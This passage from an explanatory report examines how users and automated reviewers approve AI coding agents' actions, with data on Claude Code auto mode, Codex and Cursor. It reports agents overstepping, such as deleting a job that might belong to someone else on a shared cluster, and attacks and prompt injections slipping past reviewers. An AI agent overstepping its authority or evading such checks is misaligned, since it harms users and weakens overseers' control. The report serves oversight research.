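| Excessive actions approved when the agent asked (%) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Excessive actions blocked overall (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Total time spent deciding (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

The filter removed nearly half of the questions without hiding any excessive actions, but people were no stricter about the actions that remained. The standing rules did worse, mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. All three groups felt similarly in control.

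The session was short and no real money was at stake, so it can't show how fewer questions would affect someone who has been approving commands all week. Some of the excessive actions may also have been welcome. For example, when asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and few people would regret that call.

People in this experiment and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused a much larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. In this experiment, people had nothing to do but decide, and more than a third of the requests were excessive. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use. The higher refusal rates in the other two experiments therefore probably overstate how well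 people usually check requests.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used simulations to compare approval policies, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on how strong the assumed fatigue was, so the simulations don't settle the question either. Fewer prompts helped only when the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

### Whether previews of consequences help

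People can't make a good decision if the prompt doesn't tell them what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Giving people better information has the strongest experimental support of these remedies. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved less than half as many forbidden actions with the ledger screen as with the short description. They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, up from 57.1% with the short description. But they found the ledger screen much more demanding, scoring it 43.0 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description. They were willing to put in that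 effort for 12 decisions in 20 minutes, but it is unknown whether they would still do so after dozens of prompts in a day.

The survey by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what the agent has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it may equally be that developers who are already careful are more likely to inspect diffs.

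A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans. Participants missed small errors. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed two.

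The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the original display. Both studies were small and looked at how people check finished answers. A preview before a payment or deletion might work better, because it can show just one effect.

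### Whether approving plans helps

Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject single actions. They evidently engage with plans more, perhaps because they review one plan per task and have opinions on what it covers.

No experiment described here has tested whether approving plans helps people catch more dangerous actions. The closest evidence is *Plan-Then-Execute*, the 2025 study in which plausible plans easily misled the people supervising the agents. A plan also can't show a dangerous command that the agent hasn't written yet, and agents often depart from their plans.

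Approving a plan is therefore a good way to correct the agent's approach, but anyone who relies on it for safety also needs a separate check on the agent's actions.

### Whether watching and interrupting helps

Users can also let the agent run, stepping in when something looks wrong. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers combined this with limits set in advance, joint planning and review afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

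Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study measured this in Claude Code. A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

In the comparison of automatic approval, new users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but now intervene when necessary instead of approving each step.

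That is plausible, but the data also fit a less reassuring account. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the same figures to mean that they don't intervene much more often. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, giving the user more to interrupt, so the rate of interruptions per action could be flat or even falling. People who disliked working with the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session.

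The reasons people interrupt agents matter more than the rate, and they seem to interrupt mainly to steer. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey, where developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

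Some evidence suggests that overseeing an agent can also protect people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs and watched OpenAI's Operator do eight others. Participants skipped any of Operator's steps they disagreed with. In their summary of this line of research, Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

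None of these studies measured how many dangerous actions people stop by interrupting. For some actions the number must be close to zero, because a command can delete a folder faster than a user can read the folder's name. Interrupting can limit the damage when a mistake unfolds slowly or the user can undo it. Something has to check a fast, irreversible command before it runs, and people have so far done this badly when such commands are rare.

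## Automated reviewers that stand in for the user

In 2026, several companies used automated reviewers, separate models that approve or block an agent's proposed actions in place of the user. The harness still stops before the action, but it sends the proposed call to the reviewer instead of the user.

The best-documented reviewer is the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise turn off all permission prompts to leave a long task running.

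### Which actions the reviewer checks

Auto mode reviews only some of the agent's actions:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading files, searching code and using other tools that can't change anything | Runs without review |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs without review |
| Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A fast filter answers yes or no |
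| Any action that the fast filter flags | A slower check reasons about the action, then decides |

Anthropic allows edits inside the project without review because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, and because reviewing every edit would slow down ordinary coding.

The fast filter and the slower check use the same prompt except for the last instruction. The filter answers with a single token and blocks when unsure, while the slower check writes out its reasoning first. Under the shared instructions, both must judge an action by its real effect and treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

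More than twenty default rules list actions to block, such as permanently destroying data, sending private data outside the company, weakening security settings, and changing shared systems. One case from Anthropic's internal records shows why the rules are strict. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

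In auto mode, the user's "deny" and "ask" rules still apply, according to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation. But auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as the popular one for any command that starts with `python`, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the reviewer.

### Why the reviewer doesn't get the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the tool results and everything else the agent wrote.

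An agent can write persuasive text, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a reviewer that reads this may believe it. The explanation may also leave out what really determined the action, so the reviewer loses less than one might expect. Tool results are where prompt injections come in, so removing them keeps an attacker's text away from the reviewer too. (A separate program scans the results before the agent gets them, and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection.)

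Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. The reviewer caught fewer overreaching actions when it could also see the agent's text and the tool results. It caught the most when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests.

However, a reviewer like this one wouldn't have enough context to work out whether the hotel booking was within the user's limit. It would get the call that charges £24, but not the £120 already paid or the refund terms, because both came from tools. It would also get the user's reply that £150 is the limit for everything, but not the agent's question that explains what "everything" means.

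Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having the harness collect facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether any exists and passes the result to the reviewer.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent usually continues without involving the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary permission prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next action.

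Some runs have no user to ask, such as when a script starts Claude Code overnight. In March, repeated blocks ended such a run. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working.

Users' messages can also affect what the reviewer allows. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer should block any attempt to upload changes until the user lifts the ban. Permission has to be more specific than a ban. "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting a shared project's history, because the user also has to name the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

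The reviewer rereads these statements in the conversation each time, so a ban can be lost if compaction removes the statement. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guaranteed ban.

### What the slower check gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for the first version, measured on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data.

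| Error | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check only gets the actions that the filter has flagged. It can release an action but can't add a block, so it always reduces false alarms at the risk of more misses. If the filter misses a share m of dangerous actions and the slower check releases a share u of those it receives, the share missed overall is

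m + (1 − m) × u.

With the figures for real overreaching actions, u is about 11%. The slower check releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives, so it separates harmless from overreaching actions fairly well, and the tradeoff is probably worthwhile. Out of 1,000 harmless calls, the filter alone would block 85, which would make the agent very tiresome to use, while the filter and the slower check together block 4.

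The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, since all 52 came from cases that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are mistakes even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewed call in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 calls, the reviewer would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. This is a good reason to let the agent continue after a block instead of stopping the whole task.

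### The typical miss

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite history, which the request didn't mention, or it treated approval of one action as standing permission for similar ones.

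People are less likely to make this mistake about their own wishes than about someone else's. The user in the hotel example knows whether they meant "move my booking for no more than £150" to include a non-refundable room, but the reviewer has to infer it from the wording.

Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current requirement that users name the exact action may help, but the documentation doesn't include a new miss rate. The March figures also describe an older system, since the default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

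### Serious harm in real sessions

The August announcement also covers real sessions from May and June 2026, which Anthropic examined in addition to running the test with paid testers. A model graded how much harm each session did, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm started at 7, roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a live database.

Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

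These rates cover only Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each group the system flagged, and those shares could change the result completely. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 100 of the manual sessions and 260 of the auto mode sessions. Then about six sessions in each group would have contained serious harm, and auto mode would have made no difference.

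Users also chose their own mode at the time. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval, as Anthropic advised, because their work was riskier. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode didn't make things worse, but it can't show that auto mode prevented more than half of the harm.

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before, which suggests the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

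In another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that a security researcher got attacks past auto mode later that month, in a small number of runs.

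### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April 2026. Actions that the sandbox allows run without review. When the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox, the request goes to an automated reviewer instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* stresses that this only changes who answers the request and gives the agent no new permissions.

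*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

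Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a small model that can open files in the project before deciding whether to allow an action. This helps with a command like `python script.py`, whose effects depend on what is in the script. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its developers' work, and on synthetic cases for the worst failures. Cursor also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer gave mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, Cursor took this as a sign that the policy was too vague.

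| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | Everything except safe tools and edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers |
| Does it get tool results? | No | Yes, shortened | It can open project files |
| How much it blocks | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 1% of reviewed requests | About 4% of reviewed actions |
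| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones | Not published |
| When it involves the user | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Codex may ask after a refusal, and the run stops after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | At least once in about 7% of chats |

These figures can't be used to rank the products. OpenAI measured its 9.7% on cases it generated for the test, while Anthropic measured its 17% on real actions by Claude. The percentages blocked are also calculated over different sets of actions, because Codex's sandbox handles most of the harmless ones before review.

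Another weakness of OpenAI's approval rate is that it treats users' approvals as correct. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If some of those users approved without reading, the rate would count the reviewer as correct even when it repeated their mistakes.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex receives tool results. It also receives the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. The tool results let it check where a job number came from, but they may also contain text written by an attacker. OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, or 90.2% when counting other kinds, such as deletions. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% without it. Anthropic paid for that test,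 and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review guarantees nothing and isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions. In a post from May, OpenAI (2026) says it combines Auto-review with a list of permitted websites, fixed rules for particular commands and detailed logs for its security team.

### What independent tests found

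Outside researchers have reported much higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to clean up old jobs without making clear which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and blocked about a fifth of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues emphasise that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose hard requests, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

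*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later study, explains much of the gap. It used the same 128 requests in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and added Qwen Code. During the tasks, the reviewers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions.

In 132 of 143 cases, however, the action broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in any tool result. One user asked for old files to be deleted, and the test's answer key allowed only the user's own files, but nobody had said so. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again:

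| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved (%) | With the limits stated | Authorised actions blocked (%) | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a reviewer's caution can't achieve. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated.

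Using a stronger reviewer model didn't make up for unstated limits. Stronger models from the same companies did slightly worse for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed check and the harness counts a refusal as a block. Extra facts about the files and jobs didn't help either until the limits were stated. Knowing that a file belongs to Alex, for example, is useful only if the reviewer also knows that Alex's files are off limits. Once the limits were stated, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% in a common test with nine models, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's design.

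In one run, even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually because the effect was small or reversible. The expected-cost rule can also approve poorly authorised actions for this reason.

The results are also noisy. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike most users' instructions.

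Most reviewers also judge only the text of a command, although its effect can depend on the project's own files, as with `npm test`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPER, which first runs each command in a copy of the working environment with no network access. It records what changed and gives the reviewer a short report. CAPER keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state.

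On 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, the agent did harm in 19.7% of tasks without a reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. In a second set of tasks, the command looked harmless but the program it ran did damage. On these, the agent inside Claude Code did harm in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with CAPER. CAPER rarely blocked the harmless versions of the same tasks, and a typical review took about three seconds.

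Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with models from other companies as both the agent and the reviewer, so their results apply more to its design than to the product people use. Their own system can restore a deleted file, but it can't try out a payment or an email and then take it back, so it wouldn't help with the hotel booking.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). At first, Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers had to switch it on. By November, current versions started in auto mode on nearly every plan when a person was using the terminal or VS Code. Users can still choose manual approval.

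On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. This extends automated review beyond programming, but the safety results published in August cover only Claude Code. Cursor also makes its reviewer the default for new users.

### Whether this is human control

The user can still set deny rules, which bind the agent whatever the reviewer decides, and can interrupt a run or return to manual approval with a keystroke. The reviewer also checks each action against what the user asked for, which a simple list of forbidden commands doesn't do.

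The user approval it replaces was often a weak form of control too, because people approve many requests without much thought. An automated reviewer might make the remaining questions more useful, because a request that reaches the user after several blocks is far more likely to be a bad one. No study here has tested whether people read such requests more closely.

However, no person decides on any particular action, and OpenAI's title for the method includes the words "without synchronous human oversight". On the scale of five levels of autonomy, most users move from approver to observer, and many do so without choosing to, because a default changed.

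The more serious objection, which comes from Yang and colleagues' results, is that the reviewer can't apply a limit the user hasn't stated. A user who sees a request to delete Alex's files at least has a chance to object, even if people use that chance badly. With automated review, the user may learn of the deletion only afterwards.

Clarifying questions could prompt the user to state such limits, but according to its documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask them unless the user's instructions call for it. The agent therefore asks less about what the user wants in the mode where the reviewer depends most on the user having said it.

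The term "human control" fairly describes the rules and the stop button, but a model now gives the approvals. This matters most for irreversible actions. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes systems, which it still recommends. That review works only if people read those few requests more closely than the paid testers read theirs.
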